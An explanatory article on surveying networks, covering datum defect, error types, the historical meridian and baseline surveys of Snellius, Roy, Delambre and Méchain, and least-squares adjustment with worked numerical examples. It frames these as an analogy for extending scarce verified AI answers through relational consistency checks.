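# Anchored measurement networks: triangulation, least-squares adjustment and the extension of sparse ground truth to AI outputs

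## What a network of relative measurements can and cannot fix

An anchored measurement network is a set of unknown quantities that people work out mainly by measuring how the quantities relate to one another, with a few values brought in from outside. The best-known examples come from land surveying. From the early seventeenth century until satellite positioning displaced the method in the 1980s, surveyors mapped whole countries by triangulation. They covered the land with triangles whose corners were hilltops and church towers, measured the angles and the lengths of one or a few sides, and computed everything else. Physicists estimate the constants of nature in a similar way. One experiment yields the ratio of two constants, another yields a product of several, and specialists look for the set of values that best fits all the results. Surveyors still use the older kind of network for some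 purposes. In *Rigorous Computation of Classical Horizontal Geodetic Networks*, Berk and Stopar (2025) mention monitoring ground deformation as one such use, and call these networks indispensable in some engineering work, especially underground.

Checking whether an AI system's answer to a hard question is correct may require redoing a long calculation or running an experiment, so verified answers are scarce. Relations between answers are much easier to check. A reader can often see that two answers contradict each other, or that the parts do not add up to the total, without knowing any of the right answers. The question is how far people can extend a few verified answers through such relations before the results stop being trustworthy. Surveyors had the same problem with lengths and angles. The two problems have separate histories but share the same mathematics, which is easier to learn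 from surveying.

### One triangle

*Datums of Networks and Free Networks* (Harvey, 2013) works through a small triangle that surveying students measured at Chifley Dam in New South Wales. The students placed marks at two corners, A and B. The third corner, C, is Windy Corner, an old trigonometrical station whose position earlier surveyors had established. The students' observed directions give angles of 146°55′49″ at A, 24°57′43″ at B and 8°06′21″ at C.

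These angles fix the triangle's shape but not its size, because a triangle that fits on a postage stamp can have the same three angles as one that covers a continent. An angle is a relative measurement, meaning an observation that links two or more unknowns (here the positions of three points) without giving the value of any of them.

One measured side fixes the triangle's size. By the law of sines, the sides of any plane triangle are proportional to the sines of their opposite angles. The students measured AB as 552.968 m, so BC should be 552.968 × sin 146°55′49″ ÷ sin 8°06′21″, which is 2,139.913 m, and the same rule gives 1,655.022 m for AC. A line like AB, which surveyors measure directly on the ground and use to compute other lengths, is called a baseline. A baseline is one kind of anchor, a quantity that the surveyor takes as known from outside the network. Other kinds include a fixed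 station and, in the AI case, a verified answer.

The students also measured the other two sides and got 2,139.950 m and 1,655.179 m. The predictions were off by about 4 cm and 16 cm. Surveyors often measure a second baseline, called a check base, to make this comparison. The errors in the predictions are large mostly because the triangle is so thin. The angle at C is only eight degrees, and an error of one second of arc (1/3600 of a degree) in it changes the computed length of BC by about 7 cm. Such errors accumulate when surveyors carry a length through a long chain of triangles.

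The angles already showed signs of a problem, because they add up to 179°59′53″, seven arcseconds short of the 180° they should total. This shortfall is the misclosure, the amount by which measurements around a triangle or loop miss a condition they should meet exactly.

### A loop of heights

Heights show the same ideas with simpler arithmetic. The students also measured the differences in height along the three lines. The ground drops 41.556 m from A to B, rises 123.566 m from B to C, and rises 82.036 m when measured directly from A to C. The first two measurements add up to a rise of 82.010 m, so the loop has a misclosure of 26 mm.

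Two of the three differences would have been enough to place B and C relative to A. The third is surplus, and the number of surplus measurements, here one, is called the redundancy. Without the third difference there would have been no misclosure, because two differences always fit together, however badly the students measured them.

The measurements must be changed for the loop to close. This is usually done by least-squares adjustment, which changes them as little as possible while giving the more precise ones more weight. Harvey put the likely errors of lines A–B, A–C and B–C at 5, 16 and 21 mm, larger for the longer lines, and the adjustment changes the measurements by +0.9, −9.2 and +15.9 mm. These changes are called residuals. Each is the adjusted value minus the observed value, the convention Berk and Stopar also use. *Network quality control* (Teunissen, 2006), a standard textbook,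 subtracts the other way round, so all its signs are reversed.

None of this yet gives the height of any point. To get heights, Harvey holds C at 828.020 m, the published value from earlier surveys, and the adjustment puts A at 745.993 m and B at 704.438 m. He then repeats the calculation without holding any point fixed, requiring only that the average of the three heights match the average of his rough starting values. This puts A at 745.849 m, B at 704.294 m and C at 827.876 m. Every height is 14.4 cm lower than in the first calculation.

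The measurements cannot be used to tell which solution is right, because both solutions have the same height differences between the points, to a tenth of a millimetre, and the same residuals. The solutions differ in their datum, the fixed values that give a network its position, orientation and scale, which have to come from outside the measurements.

### Counting what stays free

The datum defect is the number of quantities that relative measurements leave undetermined, however many measurements a surveyor makes. For heights it is one. Raising every point by the same amount *t* leaves every height difference unchanged, since (*h*₂ + *t*) − (*h*₁ + *t*) = *h*₂ − *h*₁, so height differences cannot be used to determine *t*.

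Measuring more height differences between points does not fix their absolute heights. Aalto University's *GIS-E3010 Least-Squares Methods in Geoscience Lecture 4/2018* (2018) gives an example with five points and a measured difference for every pair, ten in all. The ten measurements contain only four independent pieces of information, and there are five heights to find. Harvey gives his students a larger version, with seven points and all 21 differences, and asks them to try to invert the matrix on which the solution depends. The matrix has no inverse because each row holds one 6 and six entries of −1, which add up to zero. The rows add up to zero because adding the same amount to all seven heights changes nothing in the equations. The network has a redundancy of 15 (21 measurements, less the six that would be enough to fix the relative heights), so it would be very good at exposing a bad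 measurement, but it cannot determine height above the sea any more than a single line between two points can.

A plane network of *n* points has 2*n* coordinates, an easting and a northing for each point. If surveyors measure only angles, they can choose the positions of any two points freely, which sets four coordinates. Each remaining point then needs two angles to locate it, one from each end of a line between points already placed. Angles can therefore determine at most 2*n* − 4 of the coordinates, and four stay free. The Chifley Dam triangle has six coordinates but only two independent angles, because the third follows from the other two, so four of its coordinates stay free.

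The four free quantities are the network's east-west position, its north-south position, its orientation and its scale. Shifting, turning or enlarging the whole network changes these quantities but leaves every angle the same, so a surveyor cannot determine them by observing more angles.

Other instruments leave different properties of the network undetermined. A measured distance sets its scale but not its position, and an azimuth (the bearing of a line from north) sets its orientation but not its scale. The table assumes that each network has enough measurements to fix its shape.

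| Network | Measurements | What stays free | Datum defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heights | height differences | one shift | 1 |
| Plane | angles, or ratios of distances | two shifts, a rotation, scale | 4 |
| Plane | distances | two shifts, a rotation | 3 |
| Plane | azimuths | two shifts, scale | 3 |
| Plane | distances and azimuths | two shifts | 2 |
| Three dimensions | angles, or ratios of distances | three shifts, three rotations, scale | 7 |
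| Three dimensions | satellite vectors between points | three shifts | 3 |

No row of the table has a deficiency of zero. Kotsakis (2024) discusses the reference frames that geodesists use to give positions on the Earth, and treats the deficiency as inherent in all types of geodetic measurement, so that a unique solution always requires outside conditions. These conditions can come from different sources. IMCCE, the Paris institute for celestial mechanics, describes the French survey of 1740, in which a base of about 11 km between Villejuif and Juvisy gave the triangles their scale, while observations of the sky gave their orientation and the latitudes of the ends of the surveyed line.

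A surveyor needs at least enough anchors to remove the datum defect, and an adjustment with only that many is minimally constrained. One fixed height is enough for a levelling network. For a triangle with measured angles and no distances, Harvey fixes two points, which makes four coordinates. The choice of minimal set does not affect the shape or the residuals, and in principle anchors chosen this way cannot distort the network. Extra anchors can distort it. If a surveyor fixes three points and one of them has a wrong published position, the adjustment forces the measurements to fit that error. Teunissen advises computing the network first without the existing control points (stations whose coordinates are already known) and testing it on its own. If the network passes and problems appear only after the surveyor ties it to the control points, those points are probably the cause.

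### Random errors, outliers and common-mode errors

Repeated measurements of the same thing under similar conditions usually differ a little, and this scatter is random error. The 26 mm misclosure in the students' heights is ordinary for random error, because errors of 5, 16 and 21 mm in three independent lines combine to about 27 mm. Random errors fall on both sides of the true value, so they partly cancel, and extra measurements improve the adjusted values.

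An outlier is a measurement or anchor whose error is far larger than its stated uncertainty allows, for example because the observer sighted the wrong steeple or somebody wrote down the wrong number. If the students had swapped two digits and recorded the rise from B to C as 132.566 m, the loop would have missed closing by nearly nine metres. They would not have known which line was wrong, because a nine-metre mistake in any of the three produces the same misclosure. Narrowing it down takes further loops through the same points. An outlier can also go undetected. If a single line connects some fourth point to the rest, no loop passes through that point, so its height can be wrong by any amount while everything else closes.

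Common-mode error is the most troublesome kind for anyone who relies on internal checks, because many measurements share it in a way that makes it cancel in every check. The simplest example is a measuring rod of the wrong length.

Suppose a surveyor's rod is marked as four metres long but is really 3.996 m. He uses it to measure a baseline whose true length is 10,000 m. The rod fits about 2,502½ times, so he records 10,010 m. He then observes every angle without error, every triangle adds up to exactly 180°, and every residual is zero. Every distance on his map is still too long by one part in a thousand. A town 100 km away appears at 100.1 km, and a province's area comes out 0.2% too large.

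If a surveyor measures his baseline with a rod that is one part in a thousand too short, adding more triangles won't reveal the mistake, because it affects only the scale, which is one of the four quantities that angles leave free. Measuring a check base with the same rod won't reveal it either, because the measured length and the length predicted from the triangles will both be one part in a thousand too long, and so will agree. Only a check base measured with a different rod would expose the problem, and he would still need to compare the rods with a trusted standard to find out which was wrong.

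Levelling has the same weakness. If the graduated staff on which the surveyor reads heights has stretched, every height difference is off by the same proportion, and differences that summed to zero around a loop still sum to zero. Some geodesists therefore count two datum quantities for a height network, a shift and a scale, with the staff supplying the scale. The count of one in the table assumes that the staff is accurate, just as the count of three for distances assumes a calibrated instrument.

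Repeated measurements can agree closely and still share a much larger error. In 1669–70 the astronomer Jean Picard measured the line from Villejuif to Juvisy with pikes that screwed together into lengths of four toises (a toise was six French feet, a little under two metres), laid along a stretched cord. According to *A Breviate of Monsieur Picarts Account of the Measure of the Earth*, an English digest of his report, he got 5,662 toises and 5 feet going out and 5,663 toises and 1 foot coming back, a difference of two feet in eleven kilometres. He settled on 5,663 toises. Watanabe's study of Picard's stations, *ピカールの三角測量地点に関する調査*, reports that the remeasurement of 1740 gave 5,657 toises, 2 feet and 8 inches. That is some 33 feet less, or about one part in a thousand, and roughly seventeen times the gap between Picard's own two results.

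The figures alone do not identify the cause. Picard's pikes may have been short, the toise he copied may have differed from the later one, or he may have laid the pikes along the cord incorrectly. Measuring the line twice gave him a fair idea of his random error but did not protect him against an error common to both trips. The lengths of all the triangles that followed depended on that one base.

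## Carrying one measured length across a country, 1615 to 1800

A base takes a long time to measure. *Geodetic Arcs, Pendulums and the Shape of the Earth* (Lequeux, 2020) mentions a French party of the 1790s that took 36 days to measure 11 km of straight road near Paris. Surveyors therefore measured as few bases as they dared. Gemma Frisius, a Dutch mathematician, had described triangulation in 1533. Willebrord Snellius was apparently the first to use it to measure a long stretch of a meridian, between 1615 and 1617. He ran a chain of 33 triangles south across the Netherlands from Alkmaar to Breda and Bergen op Zoom, using church towers as the corners.

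Snellius wanted to measure the size of the Earth. A surveyor who knows the distance between two places on the same meridian, and their difference in latitude, can work out the length of one degree and multiply by 360 to get the circumference. Snellius's distance was about 3.5% too short, and he had no independent figure to check it against, as later geodesists did. Haasbroek (1968), in *Gemma Frisius, Tycho Brahe and Snellius and Their Triangulations*, lists the towers Snellius sighted and finds most of them unaltered, with known positions in the modern Dutch coordinate system. The exceptions include Breda's spire, which burned down in 1702, Leiden's town hall, which burned in 1929, and the tower at Zaltbommel, which was once much higher.

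Jean Picard repeated the exercise north of Paris in 1669–70 and got 57,060 toises for a degree, about 111 km. The Cassini family extended his chain to both ends of France, from Dunkirk to Perpignan, and Jacques Cassini finished the work in 1718. He compared the length of a degree in the northern and southern parts and concluded that the Earth is elongated towards the poles. A critic objected that an error of a third of an arcminute in the latitude of either end, about 600 m on the ground, would erase the whole difference. Around 1740 Cassini's son, César-François Cassini de Thury, surveyed the line again with Nicolas-Louis de La Caille, and they found that the Earth is flattened at the poles, as Newton had predicted.

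A meridian survey thus depends on two kinds of anchor, measured bases and latitudes determined from the stars. Errors in the two kinds affect the survey differently, and the triangles between the anchors add their own errors.

### The sine-rule chain

Suppose a surveyor knows the length *s*₀ of one side of a triangle. Call the angle opposite that side *A*₁, and the angle opposite the side he wants next *B*₁. By the law of sines,

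*s*₁ = *s*₀ × sin *B*₁ ÷ sin *A*₁

The new side also belongs to the next triangle, so he can use it there as the known side. After *n* triangles he has

*s*ₙ = *s*₀ × (sin *B*₁ ÷ sin *A*₁) × (sin *B*₂ ÷ sin *A*₂) × … × (sin *B*ₙ ÷ sin *A*ₙ)

The base appears in this formula once, as a multiplier, so measuring it with a rod shorter than its stated length stretches the whole map in proportion.

Errors in the angles accumulate. A small change δ*B* in an angle changes its sine by the fraction cot *B* × δ*B*, where cot is the cotangent (one divided by the tangent) and δ*B* is in radians. Because the formula multiplies and divides sines, the fractional errors add up:

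δ*s*ₙ ÷ *s*ₙ = δ*s*₀ ÷ *s*₀ + the sum over all triangles of (cot *B* × δ*B* − cot *A* × δ*A*)

Nobody knows the individual errors, but a surveyor usually has a fair idea of their typical size, σ. If the errors are independent, their squares add, and the angles contribute a typical fractional error of

σ × √(the sum over all triangles of cot² *A* + cot² *B*)

In an equilateral triangle both angles are 60°, the cotangent is 0.577 and its square is one third, so each triangle contributes σ × √(2/3), or 0.816σ. One arcsecond is 4.85 millionths of a radian, so with errors of one arcsecond each triangle adds about 4 parts in a million to the error of the length. After 25 triangles the error is only five times as large, because random errors partly cancel. It is then 2 parts in 100,000, or 0.2 m on a line of 10 km. If a fault in the instrument made every triangle err by 4 parts in a million in the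 same direction, the error on that line would be 1 m.

The cotangent rises steeply as an angle shrinks, so thin triangles add much more error. The table gives the error that a single triangle adds when its angles have errors of one arcsecond.

| Angle opposite the known side | Each of the other two angles | Error added to the length (parts per million) | Number of equilateral triangles that would add as much |
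|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 60° | 4.0 | 1 |
| 40° | 70° | 6.0 | 2 |
| 20° | 80° | 13.3 | 11 |
| 10° | 85° | 27.5 | 48 |
| 5° | 87.5° | 55.4 | 196 |

A surveyor who goes directly from a short base to a long side has to use a triangle from the bottom of this table. Enlarging the triangles in several steps is usually better. A small angle adds little error if it lies between the known side and the wanted one, because neither of the other two angles then has a large cotangent. A triangle with angles of 80°, 80° and 20° arranged that way adds an error of only 1.2 parts in a million, but its two long sides meet at the 20° corner, so the surveyor hardly moves forward. Triangles close to equilateral are a good compromise between accuracy and progress.

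Between 1784 and 1790, the Scottish military engineer William Roy directed the English side of a survey to connect the royal observatories of Greenwich and Paris, whose relative positions the two countries disputed. His 1790 report, *An Account of the Trigonometrical Operation*, describes cutting the tops off trees and raising a flagstaff so that observers at Hanger Hill, west of London, could see one end of his base. This gave him one nearly equilateral triangle in place of two small ones.

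### What the sum of the angles can catch

Roy's triangles were large enough for the curvature of the Earth to matter. On a sphere the three angles of a triangle add up to more than 180°. A triangle with one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator, a quarter of the way round the globe from each other, has three right angles, which total 270°. The surplus is called the spherical excess, and it is proportional to the triangle's area:

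excess in radians = area ÷ (radius of the Earth)²

For the Earth this comes to about one arcsecond for every 197 km². An equilateral triangle with 30 km sides covers 390 km², so its angles should total 180° and 2 arcseconds. Roy used the same rule in logarithmic form. The surveyor needs the area before he has the final lengths, but rough lengths are enough, because a 1% error in the area changes a 2-arcsecond excess by only 0.02 arcseconds.

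One of Roy's triangles joined Botley Hill and Wrotham Hill, south-east of London, to the church steeple at Frant. He observed angles of 57°15′11.25″, 72°25′31.2″ and 50°19′19″, which add up to 180°00′01.45″. Because the Earth is curved, the angles of a triangle this size should exceed 180° by 1.3 arcseconds, so the true misclosure is only 0.15 arcseconds. A surveyor who ignored the curvature would have calculated a misclosure of 1.45 arcseconds, nearly ten times as large, and altered good angles to remove it. Few triangles closed so well. Where Roy had observed all three angles, the sums could be out by two or three arcseconds, and he admits that they frequently showed no excess at all.

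Adding up the angles is good at catching gross mistakes, such as a misread degree or a sighting on the wrong hill, but much less effective against the errors that spoil lengths. Suppose that in an equilateral triangle *B* is 5 arcseconds too large and *A* is 5 arcseconds too small. The angles still add up correctly, yet the side carried forward is wrong by 28 parts in a million, which is more than the typical combined error of 25 sound triangles. This happens because the sum of the angles depends on *A* + *B*, while the length in a triangle of this shape depends on *B* − *A*. For the same reason, a surveyor who shares the misclosure equally among the three angles of an equilateral triangle does not change the computed length.

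A triangle with only two measured angles gives no check, because the surveyor gets the third by subtraction. Roy had several such triangles. Hot air made distant marks appear to tremble, and his party sometimes spent a whole day getting one satisfactory observation. Where he could not get one, he left a blank in the table and relied on sightings from neighbouring stations.

The angles can also add up correctly for the wrong point. If three observers all aim at the top of a leaning spire, their angles fit the point directly below the top, which may not be the point on the map. Roy suspected that the spire of Notre-Dame at Calais leaned. Charles Blagden, his colleague from the Royal Society, had measured the gap between a signal light on the church's gallery and the axis of the spire. From Dover the gap should have looked 9 arcseconds wide, but Roy had observed 6, so he added 3 arcseconds to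 his angle.

### Roy's two bases

Surveyors can find errors that the angles do not reveal by measuring another length at the far end of the chain. Roy planned a second base to verify the last triangle in his series in 1787, before he had observed any of the triangles.

William Roy had measured his first baseline on Hounslow Heath in 1784. According to Ordnance Survey's *William Roy's surveying baseline*, he began with wooden rods 20 ft long, but damp made them swell, so he changed to glass. He used a length of 27,404.7 ft (8,353 m) in the triangle calculations.

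The check base lay about seventy miles to the east, on Romney Marsh in Kent. Two officers measured it between 15 October and 4 December 1787 with a 100 ft steel chain, laid in wooden troughs and kept taut with a 28 lb weight. Five thermometers lay beside it. Cold during the work shortened the chain, so the raw figure of about 28,537 ft was too large. The correction for this was 31 inches. After smaller corrections for the chain's original setting, its wear, the slope of the ground and the height above the sea, Roy arrived at 28,532.92 ft (8,697 m).

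The length he computed from Hounslow Heath through the triangles differed from this by about 4½ inches (11 cm), or 13 parts in a million. The shortest route through his table takes about a dozen triangles, and a dozen equilateral triangles with errors of one arcsecond should produce a typical gap of 14 parts in a million. The agreement was therefore about as good as one would expect from the angles. The gap was also much smaller than the temperature correction, so the agreement depended on knowing how much steel shrinks per degree.

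Roy then removed the gap by reducing one angle at Hollingbourne Hill by a little over 3 arcseconds, which made the two bases agree exactly. He reported the change openly. Because the exact agreement results from that change, the original 4½-inch gap is the only evidence of how well the chain had worked. Roy used his judgement to choose which angle to change and by how much. Legendre and Gauss supplied a general rule for such adjustments soon afterwards.

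Ordnance Survey now gives Roy's length for the Hounslow Heath base as 27,404.01 ft, eight inches less than the value in his triangle table. If he had started from the lower figure, the computed check base would have come out about 4 inches too short instead of 4½ inches too long.

Roy died in 1790, and his successors went back to the heath the following year to measure the base again with a steel chain. They did so, Williams, Mudge and Dalby write in *An Account of the Trigonometrical Survey* (1795), because the glass rods could have introduced errors in both directions. The stands that held the rods could tip slightly as an assistant lifted one rod away, which would make the base seem shorter. Rods that sagged or strayed from the straight line would make it seem longer. These errors might have cancelled by accident, but "this supposition ought never to be admitted in experimental inquiries".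 The chain measurement differed from Roy's by no more than three inches. Roy had expected a difference of about half an inch, from a trial of the two methods over 1,000 ft.

Both measurements still relied on the standards of length of their day. A plaque at the south-eastern end of the base now gives the 1784 and 1791 figures and a third, 27,406.19 ft, which Alexander Clarke determined in 1858 in terms of a later Ordnance Survey standard. Clarke's value is about two feet larger than either of the others, or 8 parts in 100,000, and much of that difference is probably due to the different standards. The difference is six times the gap that Roy found between his two bases, and he could not have detected it by comparing them with each other.

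### A base that Roy rejected

The triangles continued across the Channel to a third base, which Cassini de Thury's party had measured with wooden rods on the beach near Dunkirk. Its length was 39,801.7 English feet. Roy's chain, now 44 triangles long, gave 39,808.7 ft, seven feet more. If all 44 triangles had been equilateral, with errors of one arcsecond, the typical gap would have been about one foot. The long, narrow triangles over the water must have made the typical gap larger, but probably not seven times larger.

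From these two figures alone, Roy could not have known whether the beach measurement or his triangulation was wrong. But the French had their own chain of 24 triangles, which started from a base near Paris and had been corrected by another near Amiens. It gave 39,809.94 ft for the Dunkirk line, only 15 inches more than Roy's triangulation. Because the two chains agreed despite starting from different bases, Roy rejected the beach measurement.

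Roy thought damp rods explained the error. The beach was wet, with seawater six inches deep in places. The French had painted their rods to keep the water out, but he thought it had entered at the ends and the paint had then stopped the wood from drying. Swollen rods would make the line seem too short. His own trials had shown that wooden rods at their dampest would have made his measurement of Hounslow Heath more than seven and a half feet too short, so swelling could account for the size of the error as well as its direction.

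The argument is good but not conclusive. Roy used French angles for the last stretch of his chain of triangles, so the two computed lengths were not wholly independent, and an error in a triangle that both chains shared would have shifted both lengths. As a better test, Roy proposed remeasuring the beach with a steel chain, which two people could do in a day or two, to within a foot.

### Melun to Perpignan

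In 1791 the new French assembly decided to define a universal unit of length, the metre, as one ten-millionth of the distance from the pole to the equator. Two astronomers, Jean-Baptiste Delambre and Pierre Méchain, set out in 1792 to measure the meridian from Dunkirk to Barcelona. Delambre took the northern part, about 743 km, as far as the cathedral at Rodez. Méchain took the remaining 333 km, which included the Pyrenees.

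They had better instruments than the Cassinis. Charles de Borda's repeating circle has two telescopes that turn on one graduated ring. The observer measures an angle, then measures it again starting from where the ring stopped. After twenty repetitions he reads the total once and divides by twenty, so an error of 20 arcseconds in the markings shrinks to one. According to Lequeux, observers could measure angles with it to better than an arcsecond.

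Borda's rulers for the bases used a similar idea to correct for temperature. Each had a strip of brass on top of a strip of platinum, joined at one end. Brass expands more than platinum, so the surveyors could work out the ruler's temperature from how far apart the free ends were.

Delambre's main base ran for about 11 km from Lieusaint to Melun, south-east of Paris. He and Méchain measured a second base near Perpignan, some 650 km away, and compared it with the length predicted by the whole chain of triangles. The measured and predicted lengths differed by 30 cm in about 11 km, or 27 parts in a million, which is as much as a chain of 47 equilateral triangles would typically produce with angle errors of one arcsecond. The comparison was a strong test of the angles but could not test the standard of length, because the rulers for both bases were calibrated against the same iron bar, the toise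 du Pérou of 1735.

| Measured line | Compared with | Gap | Parts per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romney Marsh, 28,532.92 ft | length computed from Hounslow Heath | 4½ in | 13 |
| Hounslow Heath with glass rods, 27,404.01 ft | second measurement with a steel chain | under 3 in | 9 |
| Dunkirk beach, 39,801.7 ft | length computed from Hounslow Heath | 7 ft | 176 |
| Perpignan, about 11 km | length computed from Melun | 30 cm | about 27 |

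### Two latitudes at Barcelona

The chain's length was now well determined, but the metre also depended on the latitudes of its two ends. Dunkirk and Barcelona are about 9.7 degrees of latitude apart, or about 34,800 arcseconds. An error of one arcsecond in the latitude of either end therefore changes the computed length of a degree by 29 parts in a million, about the same relative error as the 30 cm gap at Perpignan.

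Méchain spent three months of the winter of 1792–93 finding the latitude of the fortress of Montjuïc, above Barcelona, from the heights of stars. He later observed at another station in the city. The two stations were close together, so it was easy to work out by triangulation how much their latitudes should differ. According to the historian Ken Alder, as summarised in Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, the measured latitudes differed by more than that, and Méchain did not dare to admit it.

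Méchain had two anchors and one link between them, so, as with the loop of heights at Chifley Dam, the misclosure showed that there was an error but not where it was. The link was the least likely source, since an arcsecond of latitude is 31 m on the ground and a competent surveyor does not make errors of that size across one city. That left the latitudes. Méchain could assign the error to Montjuïc, to the other station, or to both in any proportion, and each choice fitted his observations equally well. Roy's dispute over the Dunkirk beach looked similar until the French chain gave him a third value, but Méchain had no third latitude to compare with his two.

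Observing more stars from the same two stations would not have settled it. The repeating circle is designed to reduce reading errors, but the division does not reduce an error that recurs in every repetition, such as one caused by a slight tilt. Lequeux reports that critics later found a problem of this kind when observers used the circles upright to measure the heights of stars. The critics never identified the cause, and geodesists generally came to prefer the zenith sector.

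Deflection of the plumb line is another possible cause. Latitude observations depend on knowing which way is straight up, and nearby mountains can pull a plumb line or the liquid in a spirit level slightly aside. *Central European Arc Measurement* reports that in 1861 Elie Ritter, a mathematician from Geneva, attributed the error in the latitude of Montjuïc to this effect and, to a lesser degree, to the repeating circle. But distant mountains pull almost equally at two stations in the same city, so both latitudes would shift by nearly the same amount and the difference between them would change little. A deflected plumb line could therefore cause a large error in the metre while contributing little to the discrepancy that worried Méchain.

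Méchain had one discrepancy between his latitudes and no way to trace it, so the sensible course would have been to publish both latitudes and widen the stated uncertainty. According to *Observations on the Measurement of Three Degrees of the Meridian*, a committee later examined the observations and calculations, but Méchain had kept the disagreement from its members, so they could not take it into account. In 1799 the French fixed the metre at 443.296 lignes (a ligne is 1/864 of a toise), about 0.2 mm shorter than its definition required. Geodesists now attribute about 95% of that error to the effect of the Earth's uneven gravity on the latitudes, and less than 2% to the measurement of length.

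Méchain insisted on returning to Spain in 1803 to extend the chain to the Balearic Islands, which would have given him a chance to resolve the problem. He died of malaria the next year, before he had done much of the work. Jean-Baptiste Biot and François Arago completed the extension in 1807, and the longer arc gave a metre of 443.2958 lignes. This was within one part in a million of the 1799 value, and the Board of Longitudes saw no need for new standards.

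In 1836 Louis Puissant found that Delambre had miscalculated the southern end of the extended arc by about 70 toises (136 m), roughly one part in ten thousand of the arc's whole length. The error had gone unnoticed because the two metres agreed closely, although it was some two hundred times larger than the difference between them. The French still kept the metre of 1799.

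## Least-squares adjustment, 1805 to the 1880s

By 1800 a careful survey contained more measurements than the surveyor needed, and the extra ones never quite agreed with the rest. The measured length of William Roy's second base differed by 4½ inches from the length calculated from his first, and the angles of many of his triangles missed their proper total by a second of arc or more. A surveyor had to remove these misclosures before he could publish a single position for each point. There was no general rule for doing this, so two surveyors could draw different maps from the same measurements.

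### Misclosures before 1805

For a single triangle, surveyors commonly shared the misclosure equally among the three angles, which is still the right treatment when the angles are equally reliable. Larger figures were harder to adjust because the conditions overlap. The angles around a station must add up to 360°, so a surveyor who altered angles to close one triangle could spoil the total at each of its corners. Some surveyors kept making small changes until everything fitted. Roy changed one angle at Hollingbourne Hill and left the others alone.

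Another habit was to use only as many measurements as there were unknowns and ignore the rest. In the 1750s the Jesuit astronomer Roger Boscovich found how much the result then depends on which measurements are kept. He had the length of a degree of latitude at five places (Quito, the Cape of Good Hope, Rome, Paris and Lapland), and he wanted to know how much longer a degree is at the pole than at the equator. Any two places are enough to work this out, so he could calculate ten answers. Quito and Rome gave an increase of 490 toises, Paris and Lapland an increase of more than 1,300, and the Cape and Rome a decrease of about 350. The modern figure is an increase of about 575.

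Boscovich instead used all five at once. He required the positive and negative errors to balance, and he minimized the sum of their absolute values. This gave 692 toises. The rule was awkward to apply by hand to more than two unknowns.

### Legendre and Gauss

Adrien-Marie Legendre, a French mathematician, published the method of least squares in 1805, in an appendix to a book on the orbits of comets. He proposed choosing the unknowns to minimize the sum of the squared errors. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so the method does not leave one measurement with an extreme error just to make the others' errors smaller. It also keeps the arithmetic manageable, because the answer comes from solving linear equations, one for each unknown. The rule gives 723 toises for Boscovich's five degrees. For repeated measurements of one quantity, it gives their average.

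Legendre tried the method on the meridian arc that Delambre and Méchain had just measured. He also advised discarding any measurements whose errors seemed too large to be believable and solving again, but he gave no threshold.

Carl Friedrich Gauss, the German mathematician and astronomer, published his own account in 1809 and claimed to have used the method since 1795, which Legendre resented. To justify the method, Gauss assumed that the average of repeated measurements of one quantity, made under the same conditions, is its most probable value. He proved that errors must then follow the bell-shaped curve that now bears his name, and that with such errors the least-squares values are the most probable ones. The proof is correct, but it depends on the assumption about averages, which one can reject. Between 1821 and 1823 Gauss published a second justification that does not need the bell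 curve, and in 1826 he added a supplement for surveyors' problems, in which measurements must satisfy geometrical conditions.

### The model and the normal equations

Suppose a surveyor has *n* measurements and *u* unknowns. Write the measurements as a column of numbers *l*, the unknowns as a column *x*, and the errors, which nobody knows, as a column *e*. The model is

*l* = *Mx* + *e*

*M*, the design matrix, has one row for each measurement and one column for each unknown, and its entries show how each measurement depends on each unknown. For a height difference from B to C, the row has −1 in the column for B, +1 in the column for C and zeros elsewhere.

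Measurements differ in quality, so each one has a weight equal to one divided by its variance (the square of its standard error σ). Put the weights on the diagonal of a matrix *W*. Least squares then finds the *x* for which the sum of (residual ÷ σ)² is smallest. At the minimum, a tiny change in any one unknown leaves the sum unchanged, which gives one equation for each unknown:

(*M*ᵀ*WM*) *x* = *M*ᵀ*Wl*

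These are the normal equations, where *M*ᵀ is *M* with its rows and columns exchanged. Without an anchor, *M*ᵀ*WM* has no inverse and the equations have no unique solution, as in the exercise with seven heights that Harvey sets his students.

The solution is a fixed weighted sum of the measurements, *x* = *Kl*, where *K* = (*M*ᵀ*WM*)⁻¹*M*ᵀ*W*. Errors in the measurements therefore reach the unknowns through the same weights. The covariance of the measurements is *W*⁻¹, so the covariance of the solution is *KW*⁻¹*K*ᵀ, which simplifies to

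(*M*ᵀ*WM*)⁻¹

The diagonal of this matrix holds the variance of each unknown, and the other entries measure how errors in two unknowns vary together. The measured values do not appear in the formula, so a surveyor can calculate how accurate a planned network will be before taking any measurements. For the same reason, a misread instrument can be detected only from the residuals. Their weighted sum of squares is called chi-squared, and it should roughly equal the redundancy, *n* − *u*, if the stated standard errors are right.

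### Four heights

A surveyor fixes the height of station A at 0 m and wants the heights of B, C and D. He has measured five height differences, each with a standard error of 0.01 m. Three would have been enough, so the redundancy is 2.

| Line | Observed (m) | Adjusted (m) | Residual (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 10.00 | 10.01 | +0.01 |
| B to C | 5.00 | 5.01 | +0.01 |
| C to D | −3.00 | −2.99 | +0.01 |
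| D to A | −12.04 | −12.03 | +0.01 |
| A to C | 15.02 | 15.02 | 0.00 |

Using the letters for the heights of the stations, the three normal equations are

2B − C = 5.00

−B + 3C − D = 23.02

−C + 2D = 9.04

The first equation gives B = (5.00 + C) ÷ 2 and the third gives D = (9.04 + C) ÷ 2. Substituting both into the second gives 2C = 30.04, so C = 15.02, B = 10.01 and D = 12.03.

With equal weights, each normal equation sets a station's height to the average of the heights that its neighbours imply. Working from A gives B a height of 10.00 m, and working from C gives 15.02 − 5.00 = 10.02 m, so B's adjusted height is 10.01 m. C has three neighbours, which put it at 15.02, 15.01 and 15.03 m, so its adjusted height is 15.02 m.

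The inverse matrix is one eighth of

| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B** | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| **C** | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| **D** | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Multiplying by the variance of one measurement, 100 mm², gives variances of 62.5 mm² for B and D and 50 mm² for C, or standard errors of 7.9 mm and 7.1 mm. C has the smallest error because three routes connect it to A. The direct line has a variance of 100 mm² and the detours through B and D have 200 mm² each. Combining the three gives 50 mm².

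The covariances matter when someone wants the height of one station above another. The variance of the difference between B and C is 62.5 + 50 − 2 × 25 = 62.5 mm², so its standard error is 7.9 mm. Someone who used only the standard errors of B and C and treated the heights as independent would get 10.6 mm, which is worse than the original single measurement.

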